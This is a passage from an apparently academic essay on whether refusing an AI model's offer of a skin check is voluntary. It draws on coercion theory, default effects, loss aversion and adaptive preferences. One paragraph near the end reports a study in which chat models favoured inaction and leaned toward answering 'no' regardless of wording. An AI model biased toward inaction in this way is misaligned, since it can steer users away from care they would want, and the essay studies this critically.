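The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer held a related view about consent. Roughly, pressure invalidates a person's consent only if someone proposes to leave them worse off than they have a right to be, and they have no reasonable alternative to giving in. Both views are "moralized", meaning that judging whether a person was forced requires knowing who had a right to do what.

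A moralized view helps us work out whom to complain about. Braun (2026), in *Assisted dying, disability and voluntariness under social injustice*, discusses reports that some disabled Canadians have asked for assisted dying because of poverty, bad housing or too little care. Braun argues that a proposal can be coercive if whoever makes it is also treating the recipient unjustly, as when a state makes assisted dying available while wrongly denying disabled people adequate support. Braun's cases are about saying yes, but the idea extends to saying no. If an insurer unlawfully refuses to cover skin checks and then sells them through its own app at a price Ana cannot afford, it has little standing to cite her refusal in its defence.

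But the moralized view gives strange results as an account of voluntariness. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that it implies that a justly imprisoned murderer is not forced to stay in prison. Suppose also that two neighbors have the same mole, face the same bill for seeing a dermatologist, and have no money in the bank. One is short because her landlord illegally kept her deposit, the other because a storm wrecked her car. Each says no because she cannot pay. If Nozick is right, only the first refuses non-voluntarily. The landlord owes the first neighbor her deposit, but it is hard to see how she had less choice about the dermatologist than the second.

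Colburn (2013), in *Autonomy and End of Life Decisions*, likewise sees no reason to care whether humans or nature made the alternatives unacceptable. He thinks the nature of the person's options and their reasons for choosing matter, not how those options arose. This is the better view for premise 3. How the options arose becomes relevant later, when the question is who should pay.

### Refusals over price, private data and distrust

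Suppose the dermatologist charges $300 and Ana has $100 left after rent and food. She says no because she can't afford it, so on Olsaretti's definition she refuses non-voluntarily. On Nozick's view she refuses voluntarily, because dermatologists may charge for their work and nobody has robbed her. On Wertheimer's view, the answer depends on what she has a right to, which is open to argument. If her country's law entitles her to a free check, the clinic wrongfully limits her options by charging her, but otherwise it does not.

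It also matters for premise 1 that she cannot pay. A remedy is available only in name if a person who says yes would not get it, or would get it only on unacceptable terms. Hyams describes a case from the philosopher Michael Otsuka in which people risk a disease that will leave them blind or insane. They can buy insurance, but it is either unreasonably expensive or covers only part of the loss. It seems unfair to tell those who fall ill that they could have bought insurance, or to tell this Ana that she could have booked a visit.

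People who are badly off can still refuse an offer voluntarily. Ottonelli and Torresi warn against a double standard in which privileged people see their own decisions as choices and poor people's decisions as products of necessity. They also distinguish injustice from force. Someone whose country denies them paid holidays suffers an injustice, but is not thereby forced to emigrate. Similarly, if Ana could pay the $300 by giving up restaurant meals for a while, she refuses voluntarily, even if a just health system would have charged her nothing.

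Small prices are more of a problem for the definition than large ones. Suppose each of Ana's two hundred offers a year is for a $50 remedy. She can afford any one of them, so each time she says no, she has an acceptable alternative. But accepting them all would cost $10,000, which she does not have. She has to turn down most of them, yet no single refusal counts as non-voluntary. If a remedy she declined turns out to matter, an insurer could truthfully say that she could have afforded it. The fair response is to look at her whole year of offers, but the definition tests only one choice at a time.

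Suppose instead that the assistant will book the visit only if Ana lets its maker keep and sell the photos of her skin. Most people would find that unpleasant but bearable, so their refusal would be voluntary. But a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband might reasonably fear serious harm, in which case her refusal would be non-voluntary. On a moralized view, her fear matters less than whether the company is entitled to set such a condition. Nozick would presumably say it is, since the company owns the service, unless a law or her rights over the photos forbid the condition.

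A related dispute concerns whether the maker of an offer contributes to a forced choice. Bornschein recounts an example in which someone lost in a desert meets a guide. If the guide offers to lead the way out, there is no injustice, even though the lost person has no alternative. Olsaretti thinks the case is different if the guide demands ten years of work at subsistence wages, because the guide then intentionally contributes to a forced choice. Bornschein doubts this, since being lost forces the person to accept, and the guide did not cause that. But his objection does not apply to refusals. If Ana would have gone to the dermatologist and says no only because of the data condition, then that condition makes accepting unacceptable, and the company chose it.

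Whether refusing an AI out of distrust is voluntary depends on the reason for the distrust. If Ana sincerely thinks that the assistant will leak her photos to her employer and that she will lose the job she depends on, she is in Hilda's position, and her refusal is non-voluntary even if the fear is groundless. If she just finds it creepy for software to look at her skin, she is closer to the man who will drink only champagne. On a moralized view, the answer would again depend on what others did. If the company leaked users' photos last year, it has wrongfully given her a reason to refuse, which a company with a clean record has not done.

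In many cases, though, Ana could phone the dermatologist herself. Olsaretti's definition covers all the alternatives a person believes they have, so if Ana knows that she can book by phone, her distrust of the assistant explains why she turned it down but not why she never saw a doctor. The log might record her refusal as declining the remedy, even if she meant to call the clinic on Monday. Her distrust matters more if every clinic she can reach relies on the same AI.

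### Forced to accept, free to refuse

Olsaretti's definition has an odd consequence for remedies. Suppose Luis and Mara have the same painful and eventually fatal disease, and a doctor offers each of them a safe, free cure. Luis takes it only because he cannot bear the untreated disease. Mara understands the disease and the offer, but she declines because she cannot be bothered. Luis accepted non-voluntarily because he did so only to avoid an unacceptable alternative. Mara refused voluntarily because her alternative, the cure, was acceptable. Luis seems more forced to accept if the disease is worse, and a better cure makes it harder to say that Mara was forced to refuse.

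This happens less often than it might seem, because the definition depends on the person's reasons. Bornschein explains that, for Olsaretti, someone who takes a job while facing starvation still takes it voluntarily if they would have taken it anyway. Most people would accept a free, painless cure even for a disease that was only a nuisance, so most people in Luis's position accept voluntarily. The asymmetry mainly affects remedies that are awful in themselves, such as amputations.

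Hyams objects that "would have taken it anyway" has no definite meaning until we know which acceptable alternative to imagine. Luis might prefer the cure to living with a mild rash, but he would not prefer it to never having been ill. If any alternative is allowed, nobody is ever responsible for anything, because there is always something better they would have chosen. For remedies, perhaps the natural alternative is a milder form of the same illness, but that is not part of the definition, and "milder" could mean many things.

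Colburn's treatment of long-term choices narrows the asymmetry further. He says that a heavy drinker who gives up alcohol to avoid an early death does so voluntarily, because the drinker is choosing today whether to have one more drink, which is unlikely to be fatal. By the same reasoning, Ana would accept a skin check voluntarily, since missing one check is unlikely to kill her.

That leaves cases such as the patient who agrees to lose a leg because gangrene will otherwise kill him. If his consent were invalid because it was non-voluntary, surgeons could not operate on the people who most need it. On Wertheimer's view, his consent is valid because the surgeon does not propose to do anything wrongful if he refuses. Bornschein finds a similar problem with contracts. If courts refused to enforce any agreement that someone made for lack of an acceptable alternative, very poor people could not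 make binding agreements and would find it even harder to borrow money. Hyams thinks it is strange to call a choice involuntary when the person weighed the options and acted on the conclusion.

These objections would be serious against a theory of consent, but Olsaretti offers her definition only as a necessary condition for having to bear the bad consequences of a choice, and for that purpose the asymmetry seems right. The patient with gangrene agreed to the amputation, but it would be heartless to tell him that he must buy his own artificial leg because he signed the form. Calling his "yes" non-voluntary also doesn't mean that anyone should overrule it. Colburn thinks people choose non-voluntarily when they choose an assisted death because their pain or dependency is unbearable. But he does not conclude that the law should stop them, since that would take away still more of their control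 over their lives. He would rather make the alternatives bearable, for example with better palliative care, so that those who still choose to die do so for other reasons.

So premise 3 is true of Mara. It may also be true of the Ana who thinks about the mole and says no, if she had the money, knew the danger and could have gone without serious harm. But this helps the argument against her less than it seems. Hyams points out that Olsaretti's judgments about who is substantively responsible in particular cases guide her judgments about voluntariness. An insurer therefore cannot use "voluntary", in her sense, as independent evidence that Mara or Ana should bear the costs. And because the condition is only necessary, meeting it does not settle that they should.

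An offer can even make a person's existing situation voluntary when it was not before. Colburn (2019), in *The option of assisted dying is good for you*, discusses Melanie Reid, a columnist for *The Times* who has been largely paralyzed since 2010. Reid wrote in 2012 that she contemplated suicide most mornings, and that "I choose, fiercely, to live". She knew she could end her life at a clinic in Switzerland. Colburn argues that she went on living voluntarily because she had this way out, and that without it she would have been trapped, though her paralysis was the same either way. He argues more generally in *Autonomy, voluntariness and assisted dying* that a new option can enable people to pursue their *other* options voluntarily.

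The assistant's message could do the same for Ana. Before it arrived, she lived with an unexamined mole because nobody had noticed the change. Afterward, if she knows what the mole might be and has an acceptable way to get it checked, she may be leaving it unexamined voluntarily. Receiving the message would not be enough, since Reid knew exactly what her alternative was and thought about it most mornings. And nobody would tell Reid that choosing to go on living weakened her claim to a caregiver.

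## Defaults and status quo bias: whether a no shows what a person wants

Even if Ana refuses voluntarily, she might have made the opposite choice if the message had been slightly different. Suppose the assistant had booked the dermatologist first and then asked whether she wanted to cancel. Only the default (what happens if she does nothing) would differ. If she would have kept that appointment, her "no" to the original message is weak evidence that she did not want to go.

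### Why people stay where they are

The simplest reason people keep a default is the effort of changing it. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used data from more than 100 American retirement plans and estimated that a switching cost of about $250 would explain workers' inertia. Workers don't pay this money. The figure puts a dollar value on the hassle of finding the form, reading it and deciding.

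People also put things off. Suppose a visit costs Ana 200 units of money and trouble on the day and is worth 300 units to her later, and she counts anything that isn't happening today at 60% of its value. Going today doesn't seem worthwhile, because 60% of 300 is only 180, but going tomorrow does, because the cost is then in the future too and she values the net gain of 100 at 60. So she plans to go tomorrow, but the next day she makes the same calculation and postpones the visit again. Because of this tendency, which economists call present bias, Ana never goes, even though she sincerely wants to throughout the year.

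In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as adding 50% to whatever they saved. The researchers attributed the effect mainly to present bias and to the mental effort of thinking through the options. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* cites a survey in which 68% of American employees felt they were saving too little. In the 2002 paper that matched such answers to payroll records, 24 of every 100 employees planned to raise their contributions within two months, but only 3 had done so after four months.

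A third mechanism is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Thaler, in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, describes an economist who bought wine for $10 a bottle and saw its price rise to $200. He would neither sell a bottle at that price nor buy another. If people measure gains and losses from where they are now, any change involves giving something up, and they weigh what they give up more heavily than what they get. *Inertia and loss aversion*, the running title of a 2006 article, offers a competing explanation, that people often stay put just because they have no clear reason to move.

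Finally, people may treat the default as advice. An employee whose company has chosen a savings rate may assume that somebody competent picked it. Similarly, Ana could reason that if the assistant had found something dangerous, it would have booked the visit or phoned her, not sent a polite question among forty other messages. That inference is sensible, but the format is misleading. If she declines for this reason, it is because she misjudged the danger, not because she is lazy or dislikes doctors.

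### Experiments with the status quo

Status quo bias is a preference for the current state because it is the current state. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) tested for it by giving a questionnaire of imaginary decisions to 486 students, mostly first-year business school students. In one decision, the student had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose among two stocks and two kinds of bonds. Some students read that the inheritance was cash. Others read that the great-uncle had put a large part of it into one of the four investments, and that moving the money would cost almost nothing.

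Among students choosing one of four investments, 32% of those who started with cash chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% of those who had inherited municipal bonds and 21% of those who had inherited something else. Pooling all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option half of people would choose from a neutral start would be chosen by about 59% if it were the status quo, and by about 41% if its alternative were. The effect also appeared when students chose the color of a car, though the question described no gain or loss, so loss aversion is probably not the whole explanation. A later preregistered replication, *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four of the scenarios with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each and found strong support for the bias in three.

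No money was at stake in these experiments, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at Harvard employees' health plans. Among people aged 32 to 41, only 12% of recent enrollees chose the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 33% of those who had first enrolled before 1980. Other age groups showed the same pattern, and in a typical year only 3 or 4% of employees switched plans. This suggests that many earlier enrollees were in a plan they would not have chosen if they were enrolling for the first time.

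However, some of them may have had a good reason to stay, since a new plan could mean a new doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version that kept the free choice of physician, hundreds of its members moved to it within a year, so inertia alone had not kept those members in the old plan.

Afterward, most of the students accepted that the group had favored the status quo, but doubted that they personally had. So asking Ana whether the default influenced her would probably not reveal much.

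### What happens when people have to choose

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a much larger version of this effect in *The Power of Suggestion*. A large American company began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a workplace retirement plan, at 3% of pay unless they opted out. About 86% of these employees took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the change, even though the earlier group had had longer to sign up. Most of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the 3% rate and the cautious fund the company had picked, a combination almost nobody had chosen before. Madrian and Shea found signs that employees took the company's choices as advice, since even employees who had not been automatically enrolled leaned toward the default fund if they joined the plan after the change.

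These results don't show which default was closer to what employees wanted. The old default may have kept out people who wanted to save, or the new one may have enrolled people who would rather have had the cash. One way to find out is to remove the default.

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes a large financial company that had, by accident, made new employees choose whether to join its 401(k). Until November 1997, the company required them to return a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join. About 95% returned it, probably because it came in a packet with tax forms. The company then replaced the form with a phone number that employees could call whenever they wanted to enroll. Three months after being hired, 69% of employees who had to choose were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who had to call to enroll.

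If the two groups were otherwise alike, 28 of every 100 callers were outside the plan only because nobody had made them decide. An employer that assumed all 59 who had not enrolled were refusing would have been wrong about almost half of them.

The comparison is imperfect because the firm replaced paper with a phone line at the same time, and employees who got the form believed that if they said no they would have to wait until January for another chance. But the January deadline should have stopped mattering after a year, and the gap was still 17 points after two years. The form also didn't seem to rush people into something they regretted, since those who enrolled with it were no more likely than the callers to stop contributing later.

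The gap shrank to 5 points after three and a half years, as callers gradually enrolled. They took up to 30 months to reach the savings rates that the others had chosen almost immediately. A delay that long costs a pension saver some money. But Ana's melanoma became late-stage in a year, so seeing a dermatologist eventually would have helped her little.

### The dispute over how large the effect is

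*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with about 74,000 participants in total. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would otherwise choose an option, an effect of that size would raise its uptake to roughly three quarters. The effects were larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

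White (2021) points out in *The Limits of Defaults* that many of the studies found no effect or a negative one, and that their I² was 98%, meaning that almost all the variation in their results was due to something other than chance. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the average to Ana.

Publication bias may also inflate the measured effect of defaults. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 400 results on "nudges", changes to how a choice is presented that leave the options and prices alone. It reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, and about 0.6 for defaults. In a reply, Maier and colleagues (2022) argued that journals prefer studies in which the nudge worked, and that correcting for this lowers the average to 0.04. An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 52%. For the group of techniques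 that includes defaults, their corrected result was inconclusive.

This reply is a good reason to distrust an average across studies of everything from calorie labels to organ donation. It does less to weaken the pension findings, which come from whole companies' payroll records. Leaving a few small failed studies unpublished would not produce a gap between 49% and 86%.

But even the pension effects look smaller over a longer period. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared about 62,000 employees hired just after nine firms introduced automatic savings policies with about 56,000 hired just before. The policies raised long-run saving by an average of 0.6% of income across the nine firms. A simple extrapolation from the first year would have given 2.6%.

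Part of this shortfall has little to do with defaults. Workers change jobs, lose employer contributions they have not yet earned the right to keep, and cash out 42% of their balances when they leave. Another part, which is relevant to Ana, arose because employees who had to opt in caught up over time, as they did in the study by Carroll and colleagues, so many of their early "refusals" were only delays. Employees also rejected defaults more often than earlier work had assumed. When a plan was due to raise contributions automatically, only 43% went along with the first increase, compared with about 85% in an influential earlier estimate.

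People seem especially willing to leave a default that suits them badly. Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, studied a plan that took 12% of income unless employees changed the rate. After a year, 25% of employees had not opted out, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults.

The most useful recent evidence for Ana's case comes from Germany, because it separates people who follow the default from people who don't. In 2013, the government began enrolling workers in "mini-jobs" (which then paid at most €450 a month) in the public pension system unless they opted out. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2026), in *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, found that this raised enrollment by 23 percentage points from a base of about 6%. Most workers opted out immediately. The choice was a yes or no on a one-page form, and for many workers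 the pension was not a good deal.

Some workers had started jobs under both rules. Of these, 63% never enrolled under either, and 17% did whatever the default was. Under the old rule, records would have shown both groups as not enrolled. Of the workers in these two groups, about one in five would have been following the default, and the rest would have made the same choice under either rule. The default also had almost twice as large an effect on workers who were wrong about whether they were enrolled.

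So a "no" often shows what a person wants, but not reliably. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues could tell the groups apart only because they saw the same people under both rules, and an assistant's log usually covers just one.

### Ana's decision with the default reversed

Loss aversion can reverse Ana's answer even if she is perfectly attentive and never procrastinates. We still assume that the visit means a loss of 200 units for her and an expected gain of 300. Someone who weighed gains and losses equally would go, for a net gain of 100.

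Now suppose Ana weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. If she has no appointment, accepting means gaining 300 and losing 200, which feels like 300 − 400 = −100, so she declines. If the assistant has already booked the visit and she thinks of it as hers, cancelling means gaining 200 and losing 300, which feels like 200 − 600 = −400, so she keeps it.

More generally, if she multiplies losses by a weight *w*, she accepts an unbooked visit only if 300 is greater than 200*w*, which requires *w* to be below 1.5. She cancels a booked visit only if 200 is greater than 300*w*, which never happens if losses count at least as much as gains. Her answer therefore depends on the default whenever *w* is above 1.5:

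| Weight on losses | Accepting an unbooked visit feels like | Cancelling a booked visit feels like | What Ana does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +100 | −100 | Goes either way |
| 1.4 | +20 | −220 | Goes either way |
| 1.6 | −20 | −280 | Goes only if it is already booked |
| 2 | −100 | −400 | Goes only if it is already booked |

In a meta-analysis of 607 estimates of loss aversion, Brown and colleagues (2024) found an average very close to 2, so a weight of 2 is not extreme.

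The calculation also shows how much someone can infer from each kind of refusal. With a weight of 2 and a cost of 200, Ana turns down an unbooked visit whenever its expected benefit is below 400, but cancels a booked one only if the benefit is below 100. She might therefore fail to accept a visit that she thinks is worth nearly twice its cost, but she would cancel only if she thought it was worth less than half. An insurer could reasonably treat a cancellation, but not a failure to accept, as a sign that she did not want the visit.

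The example assumes that Ana regards a booked visit as something she already has, which is doubtful if she never noticed the booking. It also assumes that she experiences the cost as a loss. Some research suggests that people do not feel ordinary spending as a loss when they have budgeted for it. In that case, the weight would apply to less of the 200, and she might accept the unbooked visit.

### Preferring harm from inaction

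Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from inaction as less bad than equal or smaller harm from action. It usually favors the status quo, since doing nothing mostly leaves things as they are. But it can favor a change that will happen unless the person acts, such as a visit the assistant has already booked.

In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) studied the bias by asking people to imagine that a child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a flu. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill, and people were asked for the highest risk of death from the vaccine that they would accept. Anyone who wanted only to keep the child alive should have accepted any risk below 10 in 10,000. Many people would accept only a much lower risk, about 5 in 10,000 on average. They preferred to leave the child at a higher risk of dying from the flu than to choose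 a vaccine that was less likely to kill.

Anticipated regret is one explanation for status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give the example of parents who would never leave a sleeping baby alone at home for a 15-minute errand but readily take the baby along in the car, which is arguably much more dangerous. If a fire broke out, they would feel terrible guilt because they had broken a norm by leaving the baby. Here the norm favors acting, so regret does not always lead to inaction. For a vaccine or an operation, though, people often find it easier to forgive themselves for waiting.

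Later results are mixed. Connolly and Reb (2003) questioned how the original studies measured the bias and, using other methods, found little sign of it in vaccination decisions. A meta-analysis of 21 samples by Yeung and colleagues (2022) found a moderate average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, but with a wide margin of error and some indication of publication bias. The effect was stronger when people judged how wrong or blameworthy someone was than when they decided what to do. So omission bias is a plausible reason for Ana to refuse a biopsy that might scar her, but the evidence that it changes such decisions is weaker than the evidence on defaults.

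Many people in Ana's position would ask the assistant what to do, and language models may have the same bias. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set consequences against a moral rule, the models favored inaction more often than people did. In a second study, most models also leaned toward answering "no", however the question was worded. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. By comparing models at different stages of training, the researchers traced the biases to the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

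A model with the second bias would lean toward no whether Ana asked "Should I see a dermatologist about this?" or "Should I leave it?" Her decision might then depend on how she phrased the question.

The study's models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Its dilemmas were also moral ones, mostly about effects on other people, and a chatbot might recommend action far more readily when asked about a changing mole. But if an assistant does lean toward inaction, Ana's refusal is partly evidence of how its developer trained it. The developer could not fairly cite her "no" as proof of what she wanted if she had said no on the assistant's advice.

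### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check a particular refusal for bias without a second Ana for comparison. They had in mind people who oppose using technology to raise human intelligence. Most of these people would also oppose lowering it. If a change in either direction would be bad, the present level must be at or near the best one, and Bostrom and Ord think anyone who believes this should explain why. If that person cannot, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

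For Ana, the test might concern how often a doctor checks her skin. Suppose she has a check every five years and declines the assistant's offer of a yearly one. Would she prefer one every ten years? If not, why is five right? She may have a good answer, such as that her doctor recommended it because of her family history, but the fact that she already goes every five years is not a good answer.

Bostrom and Ord describe a second version, the double reversal test. In it, a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and society offsets it with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence. Years later the chemical disappears, so people will become more intelligent unless someone undoes the treatment. Anyone who originally opposed raising intelligence but would now leave the treatment in place seems to have been defending whatever level they were used to.

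Ana can do the equivalent by imagining that the appointment is already in her calendar at the same price. If she would cancel it, status quo bias does not explain her refusal, but if she would keep it, she needs some reason why the starting point matters.

It can be rational to prefer the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser list several reasons, including the cost of switching, uncertainty about the alternative and the time it takes to analyze a decision again. Suppose the assistant offers to move Ana from a doctor she has seen for twenty years to one with slightly better results. She says no, but she would also have stayed with the other doctor if she had been seeing that one for twenty years. Her answer depends on which doctor she already has, yet it is not irrational, because she and her doctor know each other and a new doctor would have to start from nothing.

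Attachment can also be a good reason to keep something, apart from any such benefits. G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. Someone may love an old house that they would never buy today. A test that treated this as a mistake would classify every loyalty as a bias. Bostrom and Ord allow for this reply, since someone who fails their test only needs to explain their preference.

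These reasons barely apply when Ana declines a single skin check. She is not attached to leaving the mole unexamined, and seeing a dermatologist once does not commit her to anything. That leaves the hassle of arranging the visit, which the assistant has mostly removed.

A refusal that passes the test is free of status quo bias, but long deprivation could still have shaped it. The Ana who has learned to expect no care from anyone, for example, might cancel a booked visit too.

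### Biased but voluntary

The default does not make Ana's refusal involuntary if she read the message, understood the danger and said no. She then acted neither from ignorance nor under compulsion, and she had an acceptable alternative on Olsaretti's definition. Defaults influence people without forcing them. Most of the German workers got out of theirs with a one-page form, and three quarters of the employees with a 12% default had left it within a year.

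Calling biased refusals involuntary would also imply that some choices we would normally call voluntary are not. The same loss aversion makes Ana decline a dermatologist visit that hasn't been booked and keep one that has. If it makes her refusal involuntary, it should also make her keeping the appointment involuntary, even if she turned up on time and was glad she went.

Ana refused the offer, even if a different default would have changed her answer. People make many choices that are fully their own but that they would have made differently if someone had presented the options in another order. Someone might object that such an answer does not really come from the person's will, and the default's influence is a reason to doubt what Ana's refusal shows about her. Scanlon's first question about responsibility was whether an outcome reflects what the agent is like, and her "no" may reflect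 how she feels about losses in general and almost nothing about how she values her health.

Some of the people in these studies did not refuse. A German worker who was wrong about whether he was enrolled, or an American who meant to call the pension line next week, had not decided anything. Neither has the Ana who plans every day to go tomorrow. In these cases premise 2, that the person declined, is false, so there is no refusal that could be voluntary or involuntary.

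If a person did decline, premise 3 still holds, but her refusal does not show that she did not want what was offered. An insurer might still argue that Ana had a fair chance and has to live with her answer. But it could not claim that she preferred late-stage cancer, or even the risk of it, to a morning at the clinic, because with the same preferences she might have gone if the appointment had already been in her calendar.

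## Adaptive preferences: refusals shaped by long deprivation

The Ana who has learned to expect no care from anyone might turn down a visit to a dermatologist whatever the default was. Her refusal is probably sincere, but she might want to go if people had looked after her earlier in life, so it is hard to take her "no" at face value.

Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person formed or lowered it in response to limited options. Some think such a preference is not fully the person's own, which suggests that a refusal based on it might not make the outcome voluntary.

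### The fox and the grapes

The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, whose book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from a fable in which a fox cannot reach the grapes he wants and decides they are sour. Elster used the fable to criticize utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

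Elster contrasted the fox with people who do what he called character planning. They know what they cannot have, and they deliberately train their wants to fit. A runner with ruined knees might take up swimming and work at loving it. Elster thought this was compatible with autonomy, whereas the fox's preference changed through a "purely causal process" without his awareness. He also noticed that the fox's adjustment tends to go further than it needs to, and that it usually works by lowering one's opinion of what is out of reach.

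Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster's verdicts but finds his explanation unclear. The runner's love of swimming also has causes, so having a cause cannot be what is wrong with the fox's preference. Being formed unconsciously is not enough to make a preference defective either, because hardly anyone consciously cultivates a desire to eat or sleep. Colburn argues that the problem is that the explanation of the fox's preference *has* to stay hidden from him. If the fox realized that he thinks the grapes are sour only because he cannot reach them, he could not go on thinking so. Colburn calls this covert influence and says it undermines autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. The runner, by contrast, can say exactly why she swims without spoiling her enjoyment.

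### People who stop wanting what they lack

The economist Amartya Sen found a real case, much grimmer than the fable, in health figures from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) reports that only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows suffered more from malnutrition and related illnesses. A government that sent doctors to whoever complained would have sent them mostly to the widowers. In a passage quoted in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Sen wrote that a hungry, sick and homeless person can still be fairly happy after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies".

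Indian surveys show a similar pattern by wealth. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, richer people tend to report more illness than poorer people, even though poorer people die younger. Adaptation may not explain all of this, since people who can afford doctors find out about more of their illnesses.

In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes meeting women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. Then a government program encouraged them to expect more. They began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and would not have chosen to go back to their old way of life.

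Nussbaum does not object to every adjustment. She thinks it is often good for people to give up a childhood dream of becoming the world's best opera singer. For her, whether an adjustment is a problem depends on what the person ends up preferring. She lists central capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy and being safe from violence. If someone has become used to going without one of these, that preference should not affect which basic rights people have. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, she therefore wants those rights to be partly independent of what people happen to want. But her political goal is for people to *have* the capabilities, which they may choose not to use. On this view, Ana should have access to a dermatologist whatever she says, but she may choose not to go.

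Serene Khader's account keeps Nussbaum's concern with how well people live but gives the people themselves a larger role. As the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article on *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* explains, Khader does not require an adaptive preference to be unconscious or irrational. She sets three conditions:

- The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
- The person formed it in conditions that are bad for flourishing.
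- The person might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

Khader treats people with adaptive preferences as agents making reasonable choices among poor options, and she wants outsiders to work out with them what a better life would be. She also thinks outsiders often see adaptive preferences where there are none. They may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation, or not notice that someone is giving up one good to protect another. She gives the example of a woman who risks HIV by not insisting on a condom, because she could lose her income and her safety if she angered her husband. Begon notes that Khader makes a similar point about Sen's widows. A mother who eats last may care more about her children than about herself, or expect them to look after her later.

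### From "adaptive" to "does not count"

The argument against Ana's refusal is that her preference adapted to what she could get and so is not really her own, that a refusal based on such a preference does not count, and that others may therefore disregard her refusal.

It is harder than it seems to show that a preference has adapted. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she lacks the talent to compose and chooses philosophy. Her preference for philosophy over law has not adapted, because she always had it. Her preference is adaptive only if she now believes that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. Similarly, if Ana would love to see a kind and careful doctor but expects this one to be rushed and rude, she has an ordinary preference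 for staying at home over a bad appointment. We can't tell from her refusal whether she wants good care.

If she would turn down the kind doctor too, her preference may still be her own, since everyone's wants respond to what is available. Enoch reports that the philosopher Donald Bruckner sees no reason for people to give their adaptive preferences less weight than their other preferences when deciding what to do. Enoch thinks this is too simple and argues that a preference is less autonomous if it was shaped by injustice *toward the person who holds it*. His main example is a woman in a patriarchal community who starves herself so that her husband and sons can have more food than they need.

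For Enoch, an injustice makes a preference less autonomous only if it shapes the preference in the right way. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano for years and the victim comes to love playing, Enoch does not think the crime makes that love any less the victim's own. He also thinks autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played.

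Colburn and Enoch would therefore disagree about some versions of Ana. Suppose she grew up on a remote island that no doctor could reach, and she came to believe that doctors are useless because this was easier than wishing for one. Her belief passes Enoch's test because nobody wronged her, but it fails Colburn's because she would give it up if she saw where it came from. Colburn's test is more useful for working out what Ana values, since a belief that protects her from disappointment is just as misleading if nobody caused her situation. Enoch's test is more useful for deciding who may cite her refusal. For example, a clinic that wrongly turned her away for years should not be allowed to cite her loss of interest.

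Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, argues that treating adaptive preferences as non-autonomous picks out the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor guidance, and that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of what is good for people. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article on her later book objects that she infers too much from the harm that the label can do. A woman's preference can fail to be autonomous even if telling her so would be insulting or counterproductive.

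The last step, from "not her own" to "others may disregard it", is the weakest. Enoch accepts what he calls a dangerous conclusion, that the usual autonomy-based reason against interfering weakens in these cases and may disappear. But he insists that an adaptive preference is not itself a reason *to* interfere. Interventions often fail, and outsiders are often wrong about why people want what they want. He also says that having an adaptive preference implies nothing about whether the person is responsible for what she does, so calling Ana's preference adaptive would not by itself show that premise 3 is false.

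How much weight a refusal should carry also depends on what it is used to justify. Begon distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's well-being from those that are a poor guide to what the person is entitled to. A widow who puts her children first may know her own interests well, yet her contentment is no reason to spend less on her health care. Similarly, Ana's "no" can be a good reason for the assistant not to book a visit even if it is a bad reason for a government to conclude that people like her do not need dermatologists.

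### When the charge of adaptation is unfair

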